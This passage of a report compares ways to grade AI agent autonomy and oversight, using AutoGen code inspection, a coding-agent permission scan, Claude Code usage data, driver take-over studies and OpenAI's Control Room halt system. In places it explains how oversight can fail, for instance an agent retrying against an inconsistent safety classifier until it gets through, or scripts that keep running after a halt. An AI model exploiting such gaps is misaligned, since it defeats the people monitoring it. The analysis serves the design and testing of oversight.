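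Some settings that *were* scored can also change outside the source code. According to Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024), AutoGen began to use Docker by default in version 0.2.8, while earlier versions ran code on the host machine unless the developer specified otherwise. A program that doesn't mention Docker therefore runs code in a different environment depending on which version of AutoGen its user installs. A user can also turn Docker off for every agent with an environment variable, a value stored on the computer and not necessarily in the program, so reading the program may not reveal the change.

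The method also captures little of what is at stake. The invoice agent described earlier uses a prepared payment tool, so it would get the middle grade for actions, the same as an agent that looks up the weather. Its approval rule would probably be a few lines of code inside the payment tool that compare the bill with 5,000 euros. None of the listed settings contains that number, so raising it to 50,000 would leave all five grades unchanged. Cihon and colleagues raise a related problem when they ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They answer that it might depend on the kind of action.

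Code inspection also can't show how an agent adapts to its user or how its actions change its surroundings over time. Cihon and colleagues propose comparing their scores with tests of running agents, and Anthropic has studied agents in use. One advantage of code inspection over both methods is that it can reveal a risky default before anyone runs the program. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, although Composio consistently overrode the one that runs code in a container. A framework's maintainers can therefore make many applications safer by changing one default.

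### What became of AutoGen

The list of settings was already partly outdated when it appeared. In January 2025, a month before the full paper came out, Microsoft (2025) launched AutoGen 0.4, a complete rewrite that removed much of what the inspectors looked for. In one of Microsoft's examples, the old program sets `human_input_mode` to `NEVER` and allows ten automatic replies. The new program does the same job with an agent that executes code and a rule that ends the conversation after ten messages, and it contains neither setting. An inspector who applied the old rules mechanically would also have to grade every new program high for actions, because none of them sets `code_execution_config` to false.

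Microsoft (2026) has since replaced AutoGen with Agent Framework, releasing version 1.0 in April and urging AutoGen's users to move to it. Microsoft's *AutoGen* page describes the old framework as community managed and no longer receiving new features. AG2's classic package, which continued a line of AutoGen, is in maintenance mode, according to AG2's *Code Execution*.

The five attributes still make sense for Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, but an inspector would need a new list of settings and new assumptions about how an agent behaves when a setting is missing. According to Microsoft's migration guide, the standard agent in AutoGen 0.4 took a single turn with its tools unless a developer allowed more, whereas the one in Agent Framework keeps calling tools until it has an answer, subject to safeguards against endless loops. Agent Framework also has a built-in way to pause a workflow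 until a person responds, which should make approvals easier to find. Logging may be harder to find, because an environment variable can turn it on.

### Permissions in 2,660 coding-agent setups

Coding agents such as Claude Code read configuration files that developers store with their code, and some of these files list commands that the agent may run without asking. In a September 2026 scan, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues used a program to check such files in 2,660 public setups on GitHub (*Scanning the Harness*, 2026). This automated inspection addressed a narrower question than how to score an agent on impact and oversight.

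Kapner and colleagues found that 67 setups (2.5%) had settings that gave broad permission to run commands, such as a rule letting the agent run any Python program. In 101 setups (3.8%), a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of task, gave broad permission. Three setups had both, so 165 (6.2%) had at least one. Their headline figure of 15.4% is less relevant to autonomy because it includes setups that download outside tools without specifying a version. That is a security risk, since the tool's code may change, but it doesn't affect whether the agent asks before acting.

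In Cihon and colleagues' terms, a broad permission raises an agent's grade on two attributes, because it gives the agent a wide range of actions and removes the person who would have approved them.

The scan covered 266 times as many systems as the AutoGen study, but it only flags particular lines and doesn't grade autonomy. Even so, those lines were hard to interpret. The `find` command searches for files and can also run another command on whatever it finds. The scanner and a separate program written to check it both treated blanket permission to use `find` as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, blanket permission doesn't cover using `find` to run other commands, so both programs were wrong, and Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings. Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, so the kappas for AutoGen, which measure agreement, don't rule out a shared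 mistake.

One author also reviewed the results by hand and agreed with the automated labels in 93.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76. In the 157 disputed cases, where a language model had made the decision, agreement fell to 70.7% and kappa to 0.23. These figures also cover some checks unrelated to permissions. They suggest that a program can handle the routine cases in a large survey, but people would still have to examine the doubtful ones.

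A permission's effect can also depend on the software that reads it. Claude Code applies a skill's permissions only until the user's next message, and other coding agents may treat them differently or ignore them. A project setting that bypassed all approval stopped working in one version of Claude Code, although it may remain in people's files.

Kapner and colleagues didn't measure what the agents did when they ran, or how many risky permissions the scanner missed. The 6.2% is a share of setups that developers chose to publish, and private ones may differ. Some of the other 93.8% may also act without asking, because a user can switch on automatic approval without changing the published files.

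## Do oversight and fallback work in use as they are scored?

An agent's settings can make it ask a person before acting, but they can't ensure that the person reads the request. Scales that grade oversight still give a lower autonomy score to a system that always asks. J3016 similarly places a car at Level 3 on the expectation that its user will respond when the system fails. Both ratings are based on the assumption that checks and fallbacks will work once they are in place. Some evidence on whether they do work comes from agents in use and from experiments in which drivers took over from automated cars. OpenAI has also published how quickly it can stop its own models.

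### Who is involved when agents act

In the Anthropic study that rated 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy, the rating model also judged whether a person was involved. The calls came from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. They cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so its researchers couldn't follow a job from beginning to end. To study whole jobs, they used Claude Code, where they can see full sessions, although nearly all of those are software engineering.

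The model estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop "in some way". Anthropic's wording covers more than the approval of each action. The model also estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, looked irreversible.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked the model's labels by hand, the label for no human involvement was nearly always correct, but the model sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was involved. For example, an agent might be moderating a message that a user had written, with no user steering the agent. The estimates may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see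 them. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on involvement visible in the call, and the share of actions that somebody eventually checks could be higher or lower.

Sampling by tool call also gives long jobs more weight. Suppose one coding agent makes 990 file edits while a developer watches, and ten small agents each send one email with nobody watching. A person is involved in 99% of the calls but only 1 of the 11 deployments, or 9%. Irreversible actions can look rare for the same reason. An agent that revises a letter 99 times and then emails it to a customer takes an irreversible action in 1% of its calls but in every job.

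People were less involved in harder tasks. The model classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Calls with no visible human involvement were therefore about two and a half times as common on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. A company that tested its human oversight on easy tasks would probably overestimate how much oversight hard tasks would get.

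### Approving less and interrupting more

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval instead of the default, which is approval of each action. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also stepped in more often. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

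Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something needs correcting.

This is awkward for any grade based only on approval settings. Applying Cihon and colleagues' rules for AutoGen to Claude Code would move a session from the lowest grade for human involvement to the highest when its user switched on automatic approval, whether or not the user kept watching the screen. The grade would not account for the interruptions that partly replaced approvals.

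It is hard to say how far interruptions make up for lost approvals. Interruptions rise by only four per 100 turns, and one turn can contain many actions that a beginner would have approved one by one. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so its figures don't show whether people interrupt more in sessions they have set to automatic approval.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching dangerous mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Automatic approval probably raises an agent's autonomy, as the settings-based grade implies, but an inspector can't tell from the setting by how much.

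Intervention counts are also ambiguous, because a low count can result from a careless supervisor or from a careful one with a good agent. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been watching less closely or found less to correct.

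The comparison of new and experienced users also has limits. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results in mid-February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to let Claude run. Anthropic says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approvals. It also says that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower or to take a different form where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

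People may also stop watching the screen attentively when a system works for a long time without their input. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it sells the agents that the rule would slow down. But it proposes a sensible alternative, which is to judge oversight by whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene when it matters.

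### Approval out of habit

People can also approve an action without looking at it. Frequent requests may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked. *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (tianpan.co, 2026) predicts that an agent that asks before every tool call will become intolerable within a week, and that its user will then approve everything out of habit. This is one engineer's opinion, not an experimental result. Anthropic's figures can't confirm or refute it, because they don't show how carefully users read what they approved.

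The same post recommends a "confirmation budget" of perhaps two requests per session. The software would use them for actions that are irreversible or that the agent is unsure about, and let the rest go ahead. Suppose a session has 100 actions, one of them harmful. A user who gets 100 requests and reads only one in ten has at most a 10% chance of catching it. If the software picks out the harmful action half the time, and a user with only two requests to read recognises it 90% of the time, the chance rises to 45%. A grade based on how often the agent asks would rate the second arrangement as more autonomous, although its user prevents more harm.

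The budget has the same weakness as the confidence threshold in Safin and Balta's document-sorting agent, because both depend on the software detecting when its output is uncertain.

Some products have replaced the person for part of this work. In the coding tool Cursor, a classifier decides whether to allow or block some of the agent's actions. It handles only a small share of them, since lists of permitted commands and isolated workspaces already cover many others. Cursor's developers ran each test case repeatedly and looked for inconsistent answers, such as six approvals and four refusals. They usually traced these to vague instructions, which they then made more precise.

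A classifier that gives inconsistent answers is dangerous because an agent can try again. If a classifier allowed a harmful action 60% of the time, and each decision was independent, an agent that tried up to three times would get through with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A well-tested classifier could still be more reliable than a bored user. But no person takes part in its decisions, so a scheme would be wrong to count it as "human in the loop". It can make an agent safer without reducing the agent's decision autonomy.

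### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have tested human fallback extensively in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured how long people took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a critical event on the road. The studies yielded 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 76 metres in that time.

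In studies that compared conditions directly, using a handheld device beforehand added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People taking over for the second time in an experiment were one second faster than the first time. Many participants took over more than once, whereas someone with a reliable car might go months without a request, so the overall average is probably faster than it would be in ordinary driving.

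In a handful of studies, a sound or vibration cut take-over time by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual signal. The overall benefit of alerts is less certain. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter take-over times. Zhang and colleagues found an average saving of 0.58 seconds, which is a much smaller effect if take-overs last two or three seconds.

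Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time. They averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, such as those with 8 seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position. A slow take-over may therefore be a careful one, and some of the fast ones involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

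These averages don't show that the fallback works. Crashes depend on the slowest responses, and the averages usually left out participants who never reacted. If 19 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and the twentieth does nothing, the reported average is 2.5 seconds, even though the fallback failed in 5% of cases. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis can't show how much time a driver needs to be safe.

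The results apply even less to approving an agent's actions. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the driver got an alert to take over. A clerk who approves payments gets no such alert and has to spot false bills, because requests to pay them arrive in the same form as requests to pay genuine ones. Take-over experiments mostly measure how fast people act once they know they are needed. Automation bias affects the earlier step of realising that something is wrong.

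### Handing back, halting and undoing

When an automated car fails, either a person takes over driving or the car stops. Software agents have more possible fallbacks. An agent can hand its job back to a person, a person or a monitoring program can halt it, and people can sometimes undo what it has done. An agent may have one of these fallbacks without the others.

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

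Handing back control also requires someone to be there to take it. A driver is already in the car, but the clerk may not be at work. If the invoice agent sends a query at six on a Friday evening and the clerk returns at nine on Monday morning, the take-over time is 63 hours. This delay is harmless if the agent leaves the bill unpaid in the meantime, but it could be disastrous for an agent managing a live website.

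Halting an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, and it may interrupt a job at a bad moment. For instance, an agent moving customer records might be stopped after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones.

OpenAI's instructions for developers make clear that blocking an agent's request doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI monitors agents that use its API for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, and it can block a request. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI tells developers to stop further actions, avoid automatic retries, and have a responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. OpenAI's customers therefore have to arrange for any completed action to be undone.

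Suppose the company with the invoice agent can recall a payment within two hours of making it, and a clerk reads the log every morning at nine. The clerk can recall a payment made at eight, but one made at five past nine will be too old to recall by the next reading. Payments are reversible by design, but if the agent makes them evenly around the clock, the clerk can in practice recall only those from the two hours before nine, which is 2/24, or about 8%.

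### What a 35-second halt can contain

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the jobs that run its research models. OpenAI says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, which an outsider could in principle test.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, or temporary store, in the permission check, and OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such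 requests by default.

Refusing by default suits research, where a needless stop mainly wastes time and computing power, but it would be a poor fallback for an agent that controls the cooling in a chemical plant. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not its public services, which have their own shutdown methods.

The 35 seconds also start only once a person or program has decided to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert was among the most serious, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not. If both stages took the full 30 minutes, the 35-second halt would account for about 1% of the total delay.

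Those were the arrangements before Control Room. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring models can now pause some jobs directly, depending on the risk. That could remove most of the delay, but it could also take the person out of the decision. An alert can also fail to lead to a stop. The French journalist Olivier (2026) lists one such failure among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*.

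If harm accumulates at a steady rate $r$, the total before the agent stops is

$$\text{harm} = r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}})$$

where the three times are how long it takes to notice the problem, decide to intervene and carry out the halt. Suppose a faulty invoice agent pays one false bill of 4,900 euros every minute. A halt that takes 35 seconds lets through at most one more payment after the decision. But if noticing and deciding take 30 minutes each, the agent has by then made about 60 payments, worth 294,000 euros. Making the halt instantaneous would save one payment at most. Noticing the fault in 5 minutes instead of 30 would save about 25 payments, or 122,500 euros.

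A halt within 35 seconds could therefore contain harm that builds up over hours, such as an agent gradually corrupting records or searching a network for weak points, as long as somebody notices early enough. It is too slow for an action that does damage at once. An agent can publish a password in under a second, and over a connection of one gigabit per second it can copy about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds. If a job lasted 45 seconds, like a typical turn in Claude Code, and someone ordered a stop after 10, the halt might take effect just as the agent finished.

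The halt may also fail to stop programs the agent has already started. Control Room works by refusing the model's next request, so a script already running would presumably continue until something else stopped it.

When harm happens this fast, protection must be in place beforehand, either as an approval that someone actually considers or as a limit on what the agent can reach. That limit also needs checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline test environments to the internet, so a low grade for environment is reliable only if the environment is configured correctly.

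### Evidence for a lower score

A check should lower an agent's autonomy score only if a person takes part in it and can change the outcome in time. An automatic halt may also deserve credit, but as a limit on impact. A company could test most checks by deliberately causing a harmless failure and recording what happens.

| Claimed check | Evidence to ask for | A test on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
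| Approval | Reviewers reject planted mistakes during ordinary work | Mix false bills above 5,000 euros into the clerk's usual requests |
| Watching and interrupting | People notice a fault and step in without a prompt | Start a run of duplicate test payments and time the response |
| Handing back | Somebody answers at any hour when the agent may ask, and the agent does no harm while it waits | Trigger a query on a Friday evening |
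| Halting | The full time from the first bad action to the last, including the slowest cases | Count the payments that go out after the fault begins |
| Undoing | People have restored the earlier state before the deadline | Recall a test payment, starting from the moment when the clerk would normally see it |
| Limited environment | Attempts to get out from inside fail | Try to reach a blocked website and an account that the agent should not be able to use |

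A company should run the tests without warning, because drivers took over faster when they could anticipate the request. It should count the people who never respond, and it should repeat the tests after its staff have used the agent for some months, since a test in the first week would measure the habits of beginners.

Passing a small test is weak evidence that the clerk rarely misses false bills. Someone who misses 14% of them would still catch all 20 planted bills about one time in twenty, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. To rule out a miss rate of 5% with the same confidence, the clerk would have to catch about 60 in a row.

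An evaluator also has to ask what share of mistakes reaches the check. If the clerk sees 20 of every 100 bills and catches 90% of the false ones among them, and false bills are spread evenly over all 100, the clerk stops only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all false bills. The other 82% get paid unless another check catches them.

This much testing would be excessive for an agent that books meeting rooms, and the amount should depend on how much harm a missed mistake would do. If a company has no test results, an inspector could record the check as present but untested and score the agent as if the check weren't there.

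## Do different scales agree about the same system?

The scales described so far often give the same system different ratings. The invoice agent and two other systems make good test cases.

The invoice agent pays bills of up to 5,000 euros on its own and asks a clerk to approve larger ones. Suppose it can access only the mailbox for bills, its log and the bank, and leaves unpaid any bill it can't read.

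The coding agent finds and fixes bugs in a program. It works on a copy of the program in a container, with internet access and no step limit. The developer has switched on automatic approval for every action, but can watch the screen, interrupt the agent and give it new instructions.

The driverless taxi carries passengers within one city. Its maker designed it to reach a safe stop by itself if something fails. When it can't tell how to proceed, a remote assistant advises it but doesn't drive it.

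The placements in the table are this report's own judgements, not those of the organisations and researchers behind the scales, and another rater could reasonably dispute several of them. The SAE levels apply directly to the taxi but only by analogy to the two software agents.

| Scale | Invoice agent | Coding agent | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 3 for small bills, 2 for large ones | 3 | 4 |
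| ALFUS: mission complexity | Low | Medium | Medium |
| ALFUS: environmental complexity | Low | Medium | High |
| ALFUS: human independence | Very high | High | Very high |
| User's role | Approver (Level 4) | Approver (Level 4) | Observer (Level 5) |
| Capability | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Allowed autonomy | 4 for small bills, 3 for large ones | 4 | 4 |
| Actions | Middle | High | Middle |
| Environment | Low | Middle | Middle |
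| Orchestration | Low | High | Middle |
| Human in the loop | Middle | High | Middle |
| Observability | Middle | Low | Low |

### Reasons for the placements

The invoice agent is at Level 3 for small bills. Like a Level 3 car, it does the whole job, but it can't guarantee the safe stop that Level 4 requires. It usually fails safely because an unpaid bill can wait, but a software crash at the wrong moment could make it pay a bill twice, and a person would have to correct that. For large bills, the agent prepares the payment and the clerk decides whether it should go through. This is closest to Level 2, although a Level 2 driver corrects the car as it moves, while the clerk decides before the agent pays.

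On the ALFUS axes, the agent's mission and environment are simple because it repeats one short procedure on similar documents. It is very independent of people when measured by their share of the time. If the clerk spends a minute on each of 20 large bills a month, that is 20 of the month's roughly 43,200 minutes. The clerk's role is approver. The agent is at capability level 3 because it uses tools to complete a task that people have defined. Large payments are at allowed level 3 because the clerk approves them, and small ones are at allowed level 4 if nobody checks them in time for a recall. Zheng and colleagues' procedure doesn't let the allowed level exceed the capability level, so the company would have to check small payments sooner or give the agent less freedom.

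The system gets a middle grade on three of the five impact and oversight attributes because it uses a prepared payment tool, makes some payments with approval and others without, and has logs. It gets a low grade on the other two because its access is restricted and it follows a fixed sequence of steps.

The coding agent also does its whole job alone. Stopping is usually harmless because its edits stay in the container, but the container doesn't help if the agent stops halfway through changing something on the internet. The agent is therefore at Level 3, like a car that can only sometimes reach the hard shoulder.

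The agent's mission is of medium complexity because it has to change its plan when a test fails. Its environment is also of medium complexity. Nothing in the container changes unless the agent changes it, but few of the possible edits would fix the fault. If the developer spends 10 minutes of an hour's session giving instructions, people are involved for 17% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 8 out of 10 for human independence.

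At Level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale, users can specify in advance which actions need approval, and this developer has specified none. The developer can also redirect the agent, which rules out Level 5. The agent's capability is at level 4 because it can work out how to reach a goal. Its allowed autonomy is also at level 4, since nobody approves the individual steps.

Cihon and colleagues describe a system in a container with no tools as low in impact, and one that can run any code directly on its host machine as high. The coding agent falls between these, with a high grade for actions and a middle grade for environment. It also gets a high grade for orchestration because it has no step limit, and for human-in-the-loop because it never asks for approval. Its grade for observability is low because it has an on-screen display.

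The taxi is at Level 4 because it drives, watches the road and performs its own fallback within one city. Its mission is of medium complexity because it plans for only one vehicle, but city traffic is a complex environment. If the remote assistant helps for one minute per hour of driving, people take part 1.7% of the time. The passenger is an observer. The taxi is at level 4 for capability because it can plan a trip from a destination, and at level 4 for allowed autonomy because nobody approves its manoeuvres.

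The five attributes fit the taxi only loosely because Cihon and colleagues wrote them for software. The taxi has a fixed set of controls, drives on real streets within a boundary, follows a flexible plan that ends at the destination, and sometimes consults a person. Each of these four features suggests a middle grade. Displays for passengers and staff give the taxi a low autonomy grade for observability.

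### Fallback, range and harm

The taxi ranks above the coding agent on the SAE levels, but on the five attributes the coding agent ranks higher on three and equal on the other two.

The taxi has a higher SAE level because SAE considers fallback, which here means the taxi's ability to stop safely. Without that criterion, both systems would count as doing a whole job within a limited domain. Cihon and colleagues do not score fallback, so it does not affect the taxi's grades.

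The coding agent's high grade for actions reflects how many different things it can do. The SAE levels don't measure this because a car only drives. But a wider range of actions doesn't necessarily mean more serious harm. The taxi has only a few controls to operate but could kill a pedestrian, while the coding agent may do nothing worse than damage a copy of a program. A scale based on the worst likely harm would probably put the taxi first again. The ranking of these two systems therefore depends more on which part of impact a scale measures than on whether it measures impact at all.

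### Which person counts as the overseer

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a taxi, that is the passenger, who can't help with the driving, so the taxi is at Level 5. (Passengers can change the destination, but J3016 treats that as planning the trip.) The remote assistant steps in when the car is stuck, as an approver does at Level 4. If the assistant counted as the user, all three systems would be at the same level.

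The allowed level depends on what the company permits. A taxi company could lower its cars' allowed autonomy on freeways by barring them from driving there, without changing what the passenger or the assistant does during a ride.

J3016 also treats remote driving differently from remote assistance. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee at SAE International when the 2021 edition came out, describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car is at Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. In both cases the same employee solves the same problem, and the passenger might not notice any difference.

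Raters may also disagree about where the system ends. A call to the assistant is human help if the system is only the car, but it looks like one part of the system consulting another if the system includes the control room. Porter and colleagues accept that raters have to judge a system's boundaries when they use INSYTE, a framework that grades AI systems on eight dimensions. Their worksheet has raters write down a reason for each grade, which would at least reveal this kind of disagreement.

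### Design and setting

Cihon and colleagues grade the approval setting, so the coding agent's human-in-the-loop grade would fall from high to low if the developer switched off automatic approval. SAE International instead assigns roles according to a system's design, so by analogy the agent's SAE level wouldn't change if the developer stepped away.

Feng and colleagues also define autonomy by a system's design, but that definition is hard to apply to a product whose user can choose to approve everything or nothing. Their two proposed procedures could also give the coding agent different levels. A certificate might limit it to Level 4, while an assisted evaluation would put it at Level 5 if it reached the required score without help.

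In INSYTE, Porter and colleagues grade a system's independence from intervention separately from its independence from oversight, because a system may need little help but still need frequent monitoring, for instance to comply with the law. On their 0-to-5 oversight scale, the coding agent would score 0 if the company required the developer to watch throughout, and 3 if it required only a review of each finished job. Automatic approval could be on in both cases, so the approval setting may not distinguish them.

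### A Level 3 car and a Level 3 ship

Porter and colleagues also point out that a Level 3 car has a human as its fallback, while a Level 3 ship on the International Maritime Organization's old four-degree scale does not.

A ship of the third degree has no crew on board, but it still depends on people, who control it from somewhere else the whole time rather than only as a fallback. If a person on shore both steers and controls the speed, the ship would be at SAE Level 0.

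The third degree of ship autonomy differs from the second in having no one on board. The SAE levels depend on who does which part of the driving, regardless of where that person is. The remote driver of a Level 3 car might be needed once a week, while the operator of a third-degree ship is needed for the whole voyage.

Cihon and colleagues set five scales side by side in a table, with a row for each level number. Systems in the same row aren't necessarily equally autonomous. At Level 4, for example, a car performs its own fallback, while an AI system acts and then informs a person.

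In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, Shahbakhsh (2026) urges the shipping industry to drop the four degrees of autonomy, because one label can't describe a ship whose functions work in different ways. A port needs to know who has authority as the ship approaches, and a degree for the whole ship may not show this.

### The system, the function or the single action

The invoice agent raises the same problem. Its SAE level and its allowed autonomy are both different above and below the 5,000-euro limit. Its user's role is Level 4 for the agent as a whole, but small payments would be Level 5 if we graded them separately, as Safin and Balta did with their document-sorting agent.

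To grade the whole agent, we have to combine the two kinds of payment, and the result depends heavily on what we count. Suppose the agent handles 80 small bills a month, averaging 1,000 euros, and 20 large ones, averaging 20,000. The clerk is involved for about 0.05% of the time and approves the large bills, which are 20% of all bills but 83% of the money (400,000 of 480,000 euros). The agent looks almost fully autonomous if we count the clerk's time, but closely supervised if we count the money approved.

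Grading each payment avoids this but misses the payments' combined effect. Several bills just under the limit can add up to a large sum that nobody approved, even though each payment is graded correctly. Similarly, a hundred edits by the coding agent may each be harmless but together break the program.

A function is usually a better unit to grade. J3016 already grades the driving feature that is engaged, and IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* applies the word "autonomous" to processes and equipment. The code also says the ship's documents should state the criteria for changing from one mode of operation to another. For the invoice agent, the criterion is the 5,000-euro limit, and the company could describe what happens above and below it.

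The IMO code divides the work further. Its term "control action" covers acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. The invoice agent does all four for a small bill. For a large one, it reads the bill, checks it and sends the payment, but the clerk makes the decision. The two levels therefore differ only in who makes the decision, which is more useful to know than their numbers.

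One risk of grading by function is that the description of a function can leave out people or equipment it depends on. Shahbakhsh recommends treating the ship, its software and the people on board and ashore as one connected system. Similarly, a description of the payment function should include the clerk, the time allowed for recalling a payment and a limit on the total the agent can pay each supplier. Without that limit, a supplier could avoid the clerk's review by splitting a large bill.

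Individual actions matter most after something has gone wrong. An investigator would want to know which driving feature was engaged when a car crashed, or whether a false bill was above or below the limit. If the company has recorded each function's arrangements and logged which arrangements applied, the investigator can work this out without a grade for every action.

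## Can scores for impact and oversight be combined into one number?

Describing each function separately helps an investigator, but a company with ten agents and one inspector needs a ranking to decide which agent to inspect first. The usual way to rank them is to turn the grades into numbers and combine them, as ALFUS does with weighted averages. The grades Cihon and colleagues gave ten AutoGen applications are a good test of this method because they haven't been combined into a total.

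### Ten applications and three sets of weights

Suppose the company codes low, middle and high autonomy as 1, 2 and 3. The table lists the codes for impact (actions and environment), then those for oversight (orchestration, human in the loop and observability).

| Application | Codes | Equal weights | Impact doubled | Oversight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
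| Sibyl System | 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| Letta | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| Langflow | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| GPT-Academic | 3, 3, 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Composio | 3, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| h2oGPT | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| Dream Team | 3, 2, 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| AutoTx | 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| GraphRAG | 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 7 | 10 | 11 |

With equal weights, AutoTx and Composio both score 11. Composio can run any code directly on its host machine, but its agents follow a fixed sequence and it has a user display. AutoTx can use only prepared tools and runs in a container, but its agents interact more flexibly and it provides logs rather than a display. Doubling the impact grades gives Composio the higher total, 17 to 15, while doubling the oversight grades puts AutoTx higher, 18 to 16.

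Equal weights aren't neutral either, because three of the five attributes belong to oversight, which gives it 60% of the weight. If the company averaged the impact and oversight scores separately and then added the two averages, so that both counted the same, AutoTx would score 2 + 2.33 = 4.33 and Composio 3 + 1.67 = 4.67.

The order can also change when the weights stay the same. The grades are ordinal, so 1, 2 and 4 would represent them just as well as 1, 2 and 3. Composio leads by 14 to 12 if the grades are coded 1, 2 and 4, but AutoTx leads by 16 to 14 if they are coded 1, 3 and 4. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but multiplying them seems plausible once they have numbers attached.

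The same four applications tie for first place under all three sets of weights in the table, and GraphRAG is always last. Changing the weights mostly affects the applications ranked in between.

### Ranking without weights

A more cautious method is to rank one system above another only if it has at least one higher grade and no lower ones, a relation mathematicians call dominance. AutoGen Studio dominates Composio, for example, because it has higher grades for orchestration and observability and the same grades for everything else.

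Ten applications make 45 pairs. Dominance orders 18 of them:

- AutoGen Studio and Sibyl System each rank above Composio, Dream Team, GraphRAG, AutoTx and h2oGPT (10 pairs).
- Letta and Langflow each rank above Composio, Dream Team and h2oGPT (6 pairs).
- AutoTx and GPT-Academic each rank above GraphRAG (2 pairs).

Two more pairs have identical grades: AutoGen Studio with Sibyl System, and Letta with Langflow. The remaining 25 pairs, over half of the total, can't be ranked without weights.

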